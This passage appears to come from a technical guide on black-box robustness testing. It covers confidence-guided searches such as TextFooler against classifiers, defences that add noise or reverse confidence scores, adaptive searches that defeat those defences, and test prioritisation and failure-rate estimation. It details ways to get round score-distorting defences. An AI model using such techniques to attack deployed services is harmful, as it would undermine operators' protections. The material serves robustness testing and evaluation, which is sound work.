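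#### Does a narrow range explain it?

Raina and colleagues argue that extremely miscalibrated models give the search too narrow a range of confidence to work with. That can't be the whole explanation, because with two classes, narrowing the range doesn't change how the edits rank as long as the confidence scores have enough digits. TextFooler ranks words by the score after each deletion, so it should rank them identically in the normal and the overconfident model.

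The average correlation between those rankings was only 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The most likely reason is rounding. If the model's stored confidence is exactly 1 after most deletions, those words tie, and their order no longer depends on their effect. The correlation for PWWS was 0.28, but this is weaker evidence of rounding because PWWS multiplies two changes in score, and the order of such products can change with the temperature even in exact arithmetic.

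Results from the recalibrated model also support the ordering argument. Its average confidence on unedited reviews was 90.36%, against 97.08% for the normal model, so the two were still calibrated differently. Yet the two models had the same accuracy, to two decimals, after TextFooler's attack and after BAE's.

Rounding may also explain why underconfidence did less harm. Near a margin of zero, the probability changes steadily with the margin, so the distinct values left after rounding are spread evenly over the whole range. An average confidence of 50.00007% is only about 12 rounding steps above 50% in 32-bit numbers, but that is still enough to rank the texts roughly. In the overconfident model, nearly all the distinct values belong to the few texts already close to an error.

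Underconfidence can have a large effect when there are more than two classes. On news articles with four topics, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%. The ordering argument gives a reason to expect a larger effect here, because with more than two classes a high temperature steers the search towards the average class. But the number of classes can't be the only factor, since underconfidence raised accuracy only from 5.77% to 6.78% on tweets labelled with six emotions. That model may have been so fragile that even a poorly guided search nearly always succeeded.

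#### When recalibration can't help

Recalibration requires logits, or probabilities with enough digits to recover them. A tester who has either can search on the logit margin instead, which doesn't require labelled data or a choice of temperature.

If the service returns 1.00 for two different inputs, no later calculation can separate them, because any formula gives equal results for equal scores. The tester then has to get new information by:

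- requesting the log-probabilities of the losing classes
- making larger edits, which may move the score past the next rounding step
- switching to a label-only search

Reusing texts that fooled a similar model is less effective than recalibrating the overconfident model before searching it. Raina and colleagues took texts that misled the normal model and tried them on the accidentally overconfident one. Texts from TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 52.47%, only slightly lower than the 56.54% from searching it directly. Searching it after recalibration reduced accuracy to 18.36%.

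Recalibration can also fail for technical reasons. On the underconfident model, the standard procedure left the average confidence at about 50%, so it had no real effect. Choosing the temperature that exposed the most failures on a separate set of reviews worked, bringing accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.82%. This takes many more queries because the tester has to repeat the search at each temperature. Platt scaling, a more flexible correction, was unstable and raised the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler to 70.33%.

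### How noise changes the cost

If identical queries return different scores, a fall in the score may be an accident. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the tester wants to detect a true drop of d. With n queries for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the drop to equal two standard errors,

n = 8σ² / d².

With noise of 0.05 per query and a drop of 0.02, this gives 50 repeats per input, or 100 queries for the pair. A true drop of 0.02 then passes the threshold only half the time, since the measured drop is as likely to be below 0.02 as above it. Raising the chance to 84% takes about 113 repeats per input. Halving the drop quadruples all of these repeat and query counts.

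A search that ignores the noise can get stuck on a score that is low only by chance. Suppose it has scored 20 versions that are all equally far from failure. With noise of 0.05, the lowest score will be about 0.09 below the true value on average. If the search uses that as the score to beat, a new edit that truly improves the score by 0.02 has only about a one in ten chance of being accepted.

Querying the current version again for every comparison removes this problem. With one new query for each version, the search gets the direction of a true change of 0.02 right 61% of the time. That may be enough, because the search can try many more edits with the same number of queries. If helpful and harmful edits are equally common and equally large, it makes about 12 times as much progress per query as a search that queries each version 50 times.

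This advantage depends on being able to undo mistakes. A search on an image can overwrite a bad change later, but a search limited to five word replacements has only three left after two bad ones. Extra repeats are also worthwhile near the end of a search, when the tester has to decide whether a wrong answer is repeatable.

#### Language models that vary by themselves

A language model's score can vary because of sampling, or because the model reasons differently each time. Even with sampling turned off, the score can still vary, because a provider's servers may process the same query alongside different queries from other users. This can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

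Whether this matters depends on the amount of noise. A tester can measure the noise by sending the unedited input 20 times, which estimates the standard deviation to within about 16%. If the standard deviation is 0.005, one query per version is enough to detect a drop of 0.02. In the earlier test, resending unedited questions to Jev almost never changed its decisions, which suggests that some models are this steady or nearly so.

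Counting sampled answers is far noisier than reading a probability. If the model gives the right answer half the time, a single answer scored as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, and detecting a drop of 0.02 takes 5,000 repeats per input. The noise also depends on the input, so a noise estimate made on a starting text that the model answers confidently will be too low once the search has brought the model close to an error.

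### Adding noise on purpose

Some defences deliberately distort the confidence score so that a search can't use it. This makes the model's weaknesses harder to find but doesn't remove them.

#### Noise in the output

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, proposed adding random noise to each class probability before returning it. The noise shouldn't change the answer for ordinary users. If the winning class leads a rival by δ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the rival overtakes it is

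Φ(−δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. Adding up this chance over all rivals gives an upper limit on the share of changed answers. With σ = 0.01, a rival that is 0.1 behind almost never wins, but one that is 0.02 behind wins about 8% of the time. The cost therefore falls on close decisions.

The formula in the paper divides by the variance, 2σ², instead of the standard deviation, σ√2, so it allows too much noise. For a lead of 0.2 and a target error of 1%, it permits a σ of 0.21, which would change the answer about 25% of the time. The correct limit is about 0.06.

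A follow-up by the same group, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, tested the defence on 100 ImageNet photos. These are the success rates of two searches that estimate gradients:

| Variance of the noise | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.0576 | 1% | 6% |

ZOO's success rate fell from 69% without noise to zero at the highest noise level. The researchers found no loss of accuracy on ordinary images when the noise had a variance of 0.0001.

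Gradient estimates are especially sensitive to noise because they divide a small difference in score by a tiny change in the input. In these tests, ZOO changed each pixel value by 0.0001 in either direction. Noise of 0.01 in each probability then produces an error of about 70 in the estimated slope. For comparison, if a pixel value can range from 0 to 1, the average slope of a probability over that range is at most 1.

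ZOO also takes the logarithm of the probabilities, and Khan and colleagues consider this the main reason for its failure. When a class has a probability of 0.01, noise of 0.001 in that probability becomes noise of about 0.1 in its logarithm.

The tests don't include searches such as Square Attack, which should tolerate more noise because they don't divide by a tiny step. Park and colleagues did try larger steps with ZOO, which slightly raised its success against the defence but greatly reduced it against the undefended model.

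Khan and colleagues reported that averaging 10, 50 or 100 repeated queries didn't help ZOO against noise. Park and colleagues later found that this depended on how ZOO updated the image. With a different update procedure, the Newton solver, averaging let the search succeed again on handwritten digits and small colour photos.

Khan and colleagues also argued that averaging would still leave some error, because the average logarithm of a noisy probability differs from the logarithm of the true one. The tester can avoid this by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The noise averages to zero, so the remaining error shrinks as the tester adds repeats.

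#### Noise in the input or the model

A service can instead add noise to the image before the model processes it, or randomly change how the model works. In *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023) divide these defences into those that add noise and those that make other random changes, such as resizing the image. They tested new defences of the second kind on vision transformers, which split an image into patches. One drops random patches from each query, and another shuffles the information about where some patches belong. They report a better trade-off between protection and accuracy on ordinary images than with earlier random defences.

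All of these affect an accept-or-reject search in the same way. A change that lowered the score on one query may not lower it on the next, because the image or the model varies slightly each time. Gu and colleagues compare the result to a random walk. But as the coin-toss calculation shows, a search with a small advantage in each comparison still makes progress given enough queries.

Gu and colleagues doubt that averaging would defeat these defences, because it needs so many queries and because the averaged gradient is still wrong for a model with a highly curved response. The second reason holds if the aim is to recover the original model's gradient. But a tester who wants inputs that usually mislead the defended service should follow the service's average score, which repeated queries estimate.

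Input noise harms ordinary users more than a little output noise does, because it can change the answer on any image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, measured its effects on small colour photos. Input noise reduced accuracy without an attack from 94.78% to 91.05% and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.52% to 6.32%, but it increased accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack from 0.09% to 49.15%.

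### Reversing the score

The defence proposed by Chen and colleagues uses no noise. It changes the logits after the model has made its decision, so that the score often moves the wrong way. In its simplest form, it divides the margin into intervals six units wide and reverses the order inside each one. For a true margin m between 0 and 6, the service aims to report 6 − m:

| True margin | Reported margin |
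|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |

An edit that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 raises the reported margin from 1 to 2, so the search discards it. At a true margin of 5.9, any edit that lowers the true margin without making the model fail raises the reported one, so the search can make progress only by finding an edit that makes the model fail outright. The reported margin is negative only when the true margin is, so the model's answer doesn't change.

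The defence also adjusts the other logits to bring the top probability closer to a well-calibrated value. On the same photos, it reduced ECE from 3.52% to 2.46% and left accuracy without an attack almost unchanged at 94.84%. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, accuracy was 80.59% with the defence and 0.09% without it. The scores were better calibrated but far less useful to the search, which is strong evidence that how the scores rank nearby edits matters more than calibration. On ImageNet, the defence reduced one network's ECE from 5.42% to 4.30% and raised its accuracy under the same search from 9.25% to 62.51%.

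Better calibration on average can still mean worse confidence on a particular image. A reported margin of 1 is possible only if the top probability is at most 0.73, because the second most likely class must have more than a third as much. If an image's confidence should be 0.99, the defence can't report both that and a margin of 1, so it has to compromise. The defence adds little computing time, about 0.15 milliseconds per image on top of 1.02.

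#### Searches that adapt

A tester who suspects a reversed score can look for edits that raise it. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries on the small photos, and accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They then replaced the sharp reversal with a smooth wave, in which the reported margin rises in some places and falls in others. Accuracy under the same search was then 76.41%, and they concluded that the smooth wave could mislead adaptive searches too.

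*Dashed Line Defense* describes a simple way around both versions. The search lowers the reported margin until it has failed to improve for a set number of rounds, then tries to raise it, and switches again each time this happens. The paper also tests simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the score worse, but less often as the search continues.

The paper then proposes a defence that mixes the two directions more finely by dividing each interval into narrow bands and reversing the order in every other band. With its standard settings, a true margin of 5.9 becomes 0.03 and one of 5.8 becomes 5.86. A search that only lowers or only raises the score gets stuck.

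The tests used Square Attack with 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet photos that the undefended model had classified correctly. These are the accuracies for a network called RegNet-Y:

| Defence | No search | Standard search | Search that switches direction | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 95.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| Reversed intervals (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
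| Smooth wave (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Alternating bands (*Dashed Line Defense*) | 100% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

Of the defences, reversed intervals protect best against the standard search but worst against a search that switches direction. The smooth wave also loses much of its protection against the switching search, although Chen and colleagues had concluded that it would hold. They allowed only 100 queries, which may have been too few for an adaptive search to find a useful direction, and their search switched without waiting for progress to stall.

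Alternating bands hold up best. The most effective search against them is simulated annealing, which lowers accuracy to 66.3%. But simulated annealing evidently makes poor use of the score, since even on the undefended model it lowers accuracy only to 61.5%, while the standard search lowers it to 3.1%. The defence has therefore removed most of the benefit of guidance, though the search still finds failures in about a third of the photos.

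The other two searches do worse than that against alternating bands, because they follow misleading scores. A tester can limit this harm by relying less on the score, so such a defence is unlikely to protect a model much better than hiding the scores altogether.

Alternating bands make the reported confidence unreliable for ordinary users. In a two-class model, a true margin of 5.9 corresponds to a confidence of 0.997, but the reported margin of 0.03 gives 0.51. The answer is still right, but the reported confidence would mislead anyone who uses it to decide which cases need a human check.

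#### Testing a model behind a distorted score

Neither way of reversing the score changes which inputs the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't stop searches that use only the model's labels, or the transfer of failures found on another model. They also warn that the defence would raise the model's result on AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests, without making the model more robust. A developer should therefore turn off such a defence before testing and search on the original logits.

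An outside tester can't turn off a service's changes to its confidence scores, but can check for them. Sending the same input several times reveals random noise. A fixed distortion gives the same score every time, so detecting it requires a failing input, which could come from a label-only search. As the tester moves in small steps from the original input to the failing one, the margin should usually fall fairly smoothly. Repeated jumps at regular intervals, or a score that climbs until just before the answer changes, suggest that the service is altering the scores.

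## Which failures does confidence-guided search miss or misrepresent?

The searches described so far start from an input with a known right answer and edit it until the model's confidence in that answer falls. Test selection instead uses confidence to choose which inputs from a large unlabelled set a person should label first.

An edit search can find confident errors, meaning wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, because it is guided only by the score of the right answer. For example, replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" made a classifier call a positive review negative with 100% confidence. Test selection by uncertainty, however, ranks such errors last, because the model's measured uncertainty on them is low.

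### Choosing which inputs to label

Labelling can cost far more than running the model. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, note that more than 49,000 workers spent about nine years labelling the ImageNet photos. Their method runs the model once on every input and calculates

DeepGini = 1 − Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. A person then labels the inputs with the highest scores first. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. The score is the chance that two random draws from the model's probabilities would pick different classes, so it is highest when all classes are equally likely.

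Simpler scores than DeepGini include one minus the top probability, and the gap between the top two probabilities. With two classes, all three scores rank inputs in the same order, but with three classes they can disagree. For example, an input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a DeepGini score of 0.5, and an input with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a score of 0.56. DeepGini therefore ranks the second input above the first, while both simpler scores rank the first above the second.

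Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, tested whether these differences matter. They trained 100 models for each of four tasks and compared DeepGini with 38 other ways of ordering the test inputs. Their measure, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), is roughly the share of errors found so far, averaged over the whole list. A random order scores 50%. Each cell gives the result on ordinary inputs, then on a set that also contains corrupted ones:

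| Task | DeepGini | One minus top probability | Surprise | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.22%, 87.80% | 98.22%, 88.09% | 92.48%, 69.73% | 38.64%, 44.97% |
| Photos of clothing | 86.35%, 72.36% | 86.42%, 72.26% | 76.71%, 71.48% | 41.25%, 45.35% |
| Small colour photos | 70.89%, 68.90% | 70.81%, 68.79% | 61.17%, 57.93% | 48.58%, 46.52% |
| Film reviews | 73.52%, 68.93% | 73.52%, 68.93% | 66.20%, 65.18% | 26.53%, 30.82% |

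Surprise measures how far the network's activations on an input are from its activations on the training examples, and neuron coverage measures how many neurons the input activates. Uncertainty beats both on every task, and the simplest version does as well as DeepGini. The lower scores on the corrupted sets don't necessarily mean that the ranking got worse, because even a perfect order has an APFD of only 75% when half of the inputs fail.

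Feng and colleagues reported an APFD above 98% on a set that included adversarial examples of digits. Weiss and Tonella consider such a test unfair. Most methods for producing adversarial examples make the smallest change that causes an error, so the model is still nearly undecided between the right answer and the wrong one, and DeepGini detects this easily. The model is also nearly undecided on many failures found by confidence-guided search, because the search stops as soon as the margin drops below zero. A tester who wants to know whether an edit can also cause a confident error has to continue the search past that point.

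*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 13 selection strategies on 17 language models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or not. Uncertainty helped to find failures early, but the results varied a lot between tasks and models. The models' accuracy on the full test sets ranged from 42% to 99%. With the least accurate models, a tester who picks inputs at random already finds an error more than half the time, so testing inputs in a better order can't save much labelling.

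### Errors the model is confident about

Searching only low-confidence inputs misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 inputs with high confidence and gets 90 wrong, and labels another 1,000 with low confidence and gets 300 wrong. A tester who checks only the 1,000 low-confidence inputs finds 300 of the 390 errors with a tenth of the work of checking everything, but misses the other 90. Those 90 may be more harmful, because many services send only low-confidence answers to a person for checking.

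Researchers use the term "unknown unknowns" for confident errors that a model's developers don't know about. These errors often come from gaps in the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on white cats and black dogs may label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) distinguishes errors near the decision boundary from confident errors on inputs unlike the training data. Uncertainty detects the first kind well but may miss the second. Conversely, methods that look for atypical predictions can miss errors caused by similar classes. A tester therefore needs both signals to find both kinds of error.

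One such signal comes from the training data. *CAFD* (2026) describes a method called DATIS, which checks the labels of the training examples nearest to an input. If the model predicts "cat" with 99% confidence but four of the five nearest examples are dogs, the input moves up the queue. DATIS needs the labelled training set, so an outside tester who can only send queries can't use it as designed. *AdaStop* (2026) mentions another method, FAST, which addresses overconfidence by choosing which of the model's features to use.

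That tester can still sort the confident inputs into groups, label a few from each, and label more wherever errors turn up. Suppose the 9,000 confident inputs form 30 groups of 300, and all 90 errors are in one group. By labeling ten inputs per group, the tester would find about three errors, with a 3% chance of finding none. Labeling 100 more inputs from the group with errors would then reveal about 30 more, compared with about one if those 100 labels were spread across all the confident inputs. If the errors are scattered evenly across the groups, this method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

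### Why the share of failing queries is not a failure rate

A guided search changes which inputs the model receives, so the share of the search's queries that fail doesn't show how often the model fails in use. In the earlier six-word example, a guided search needed about 60 queries to find a one-in-a-million failure. Reporting that one query in 60 fails would overstate the failure rate on randomly drawn inputs by a factor of almost 17,000.

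The success rate also doesn't measure how often the model fails, because it counts starting inputs instead of queries. A search can succeed on every photo in a test even if failures are extremely rare among the permitted changes to each photo.

In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of the next input affects an estimate of the failure rate. They modeled this with a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. In one experiment, they changed each color value in CIFAR-10 photos by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and recorded how often four classifiers misclassified the photos.

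Three of their rules made small, medium or large random changes to the current noise. A fourth drew new noise independently and uniformly each time. None of the rules used the model's confidence, so the experiment doesn't test confidence-guided search directly. The researchers compared each rule's share of failures with a reference rate from separate uniform draws. The last four columns give the difference in percentage points:

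| Classifier | Reference failure rate | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 15.9% | 14.2 | 10.2 | 17.8 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | 17.4% | 18.6 | 15.6 | 23.8 | 12.2 |
| VGG-16 | 14.4% | 14.1 | 10.0 | 19.1 | 6.4 |

Independent draws came closest on all four classifiers, but this is weak evidence because they were only 3 to 4 points closer than medium changes and the standard errors are about 10 points. The other columns don't follow the theory, which predicts smaller differences for rules that move away from their starting point faster. Large changes move faster than small or medium ones but had the largest differences.

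The independent draws should also have matched the reference much more closely, since both come from the same kind of noise. With 50,000 draws on the same photos, chance would shift the result by about 0.2 points, but the gap was 6 to 12 points. The standard errors are close to what you would get from averaging over only ten photos if most of them failed either almost always or almost never. Differences between photos may therefore have affected the results more than differences between the rules.

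Theory supports independent draws more strongly than this experiment does. Small changes produce a series of nearly identical inputs, which carry less information than the same number of separate draws. Xu and colleagues estimate that, under the small-change rule, the influence of an earlier state fades over roughly 50 steps. If so, 5,000 steps may provide only as much information as about 50 independent draws. But the small-change rule moves in every direction equally, so it would reach the right rate if it ran long enough. An accept-or-reject search keeps moving towards failure, and running it longer doesn't remove that bias.

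### Recovering a failure rate

A tester can sometimes correct for a biased choice of inputs by counting each failure as one divided by its input's chance of selection. The tester must know each input's chance, and it must be above zero for every input that could fail.

Take the 10,000 inputs from before, and suppose the tester labels each uncertain input with a probability of 0.5 and each confident one with a probability of 0.1. On average, this takes 500 + 900 = 1,400 labels and finds 150 + 9 = 159 errors. The raw share of errors is 11.4%. The weighted total is

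150/0.5 + 9/0.1 = 390 errors,

or 3.9% of the 10,000 inputs, which is the true rate. This design also finds some confident errors, each of which adds ten to the estimate. A few more or fewer of them by chance would therefore change the result noticeably.

This correction isn't possible if testers label only the inputs with the highest DeepGini scores, because the rest have no chance of selection. Asgari and colleagues tested several statistical sampling strategies and found that these made accuracy estimates more robust without consistently finding fewer failures.

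Weighting rarely works for an accept-or-reject search on one input, because the chance of reaching a particular edited version depends on every earlier proposal and response, and the tester usually can't calculate that chance. The search may also be unable to reach some failures.

Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks, can estimate the failure rate using confidence as its score, provided that it samples fairly from the inputs beyond each threshold. Ordinary guided search doesn't sample this way. Splitting can also miss isolated failures surrounded by inputs that the model answers correctly with high confidence. A run that misses them underestimates the failure rate, even if the average over many runs would be correct.

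When failures aren't very rare, the simplest solution is to use guided search to find examples and a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

### Which inputs count as natural?

A failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs it is measured over. Uniform noise on photos is easy to sample, but cameras don't produce it. Choosing a distribution is harder for text, because random strings of tokens look nothing like what people write.

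Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, compared estimates of how often a random prompt makes a language model produce at least 20,000 tokens. One set of prompts consisted mostly of rare characters from several scripts. The other came from a diffusion language model, which generates text from random noise, and consisted of somewhat odd English. These are the estimates for six of the ten models:

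| Model | Rare-character prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 1.17% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.04% | 0.21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.82% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.31% | 0.46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |

For five of the ten models, the estimates from rare characters and from English prompts differ by a factor of more than ten. The direction of the difference varies between models, so the type of prompt also affects how the models compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to produce such a long response with rare characters, but their estimated probabilities are within a factor of 1.6 of each other with English prompts.

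Perplexity measures how natural the prompts were, and is calculated here per character because models split rare characters into several tokens. Among prompts that triggered a long response, the median was about 38,000 for rare characters and 3.6 for English, compared with 1.9 for real user prompts. A perplexity filter that flagged about 1% of the real prompts also flagged 68% of the English ones and all of the rare-character ones. The English prompts are therefore much closer to real use, but still easy to tell apart from it. Neither estimate is a failure rate for actual users.

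The sets differ in length as well as naturalness, with the English prompts having about five times as many characters. The rare-character estimates also come from a single published run per model. Some of the gap may therefore be due to length or chance.

### Do edited inputs keep their right answer?

A search counts a failure when the model's answer no longer matches the original label. If an edit changes the right answer, for example by replacing "good" with "bad" in a review, the search counts a correct answer as a failure.

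Guided search makes this problem worse because it looks for edits that lower confidence in the original answer, and an edit that changes the meaning should lower it. Suppose 5% of the permitted edits change the right answer, and the model correctly changes its answer for 90% of them. Suppose also that 2% of the remaining edits mislead the model. Then 4.5% of all edits look like failures but are invalid because the model's new answer is right, and 1.9% are real failures. About 70% of the apparent failures are therefore invalid, even though only 5% of the permitted edits change the right answer.

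The share of invalid failures is even higher on a more robust model. If only 0.5% of the valid edits mislead the model, about 90% of the reported failures are invalid, so the search reports mostly cases in which the model was right.

Human checks of synonym attacks have reached very different conclusions, partly because the human judges answered different questions. Jin and colleagues asked people to label film reviews that TextFooler had edited, and 92% of the labels matched those of the originals. *BERT is Robust!* had people judge individual word substitutions and combined these judgements with a probability calculation. It concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning.

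Both results can be right. A review can lose part of its meaning and still be clearly positive, so for a sentiment classifier, checking the label is more relevant than checking the meaning. In question answering, even a small change in meaning can change the right answer. Readers should also be able to answer "can't tell", since an edit can make a text ambiguous, leaving no definite right answer for the model to get wrong.

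Similarity thresholds can't replace these checks. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so word vectors trained on ordinary text often place them close together. A sentence-level similarity score may barely change when one word in a long review is changed, even if that word is "not". Raising the threshold removes some invalid edits but also some valid ones, and the right level depends on the task and the length of the text.

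A tester who can't check every failure can check a random sample. If a search succeeds on 80% of inputs and people judge 70 of 100 sampled failures valid, the confirmed success rate is about 56%. The 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, which gives the 56% a standard error of about 4 points. The true share of inputs with a valid failure could be higher, because the search stopped at an invalid edit on some inputs and might have found a valid one later. *SECA* uses its second language model to reject invalid edits during the search, so the search can continue past them.

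The search also misses the opposite kind of error, in which an edit changes the right answer but the model's answer stays the same. For example, a classifier might still label a review positive after "good" is changed to "bad". A search for falling confidence discards that edit. Finding these errors requires a separate test that uses edits meant to change the right answer and treats high confidence in the old answer as a sign of failure.

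### Finding the same weakness repeatedly

A hundred failures may all have the same cause. If a classifier misreads one unusual synonym, a guided search can use it in many reviews, and the number of failures will mostly depend on how many reviews contain a word the synonym can replace.

Xu and colleagues also compared software-testing tools that change a program's input at random to trigger bugs. In tests on OpenSSL, an encryption library, MOpt triggered bugs an average of 20,298 times per run, but it was the same bug every time. Honggfuzz triggered bugs only 1,067 times but found an average of 1.4 different ones.

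*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct faults in models by grouping wrongly classified inputs with similar features and treating each group as one fault. This is an approximation, because one cause can affect inputs that look very different, and similar inputs can fail for different reasons. To test a suspected cause, the tester can change only that feature in new inputs and check whether the errors change with it.

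A search can also reward variety directly. *AdaStop* describes DeepGD, which combines the DeepGini score with geometric diversity. Geometric diversity uses features from another model to measure how spread out a set of inputs is. For two feature vectors of length 1, it equals 1 − s², where s is their cosine similarity, so identical vectors score 0 and orthogonal ones score 1. Adding a near-copy of an earlier input therefore gains almost nothing, even if the model is very unsure about it.

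In a search that edits inputs, the tester can penalise similarity to earlier failures or ban a substitution after it has caused a few failures. Whether two failures count as different depends on how the search measures similarity. Arif and colleagues explain that TESTNAV favours candidates that are far from the others in accuracy loss and fidelity. Two different combinations of corruptions can score nearly the same on both, so the search may treat them as duplicates even though they expose different weaknesses.

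Random sampling can also give a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. *AdaStop* mentions Chao's estimator, which researchers use in document screening to estimate the total number of relevant documents. In its simplest form, if a random sample shows f₁ weaknesses exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, at least about f₁²/(2f₂) more remain unseen. If eight weaknesses appear once and four appear twice, the estimate is at least about eight more. The formula assumes independent draws from the same distribution, which a guided search does not provide. A search that keeps returning to one weakness finds few others exactly once, so the formula would give a low estimate of how many remain.
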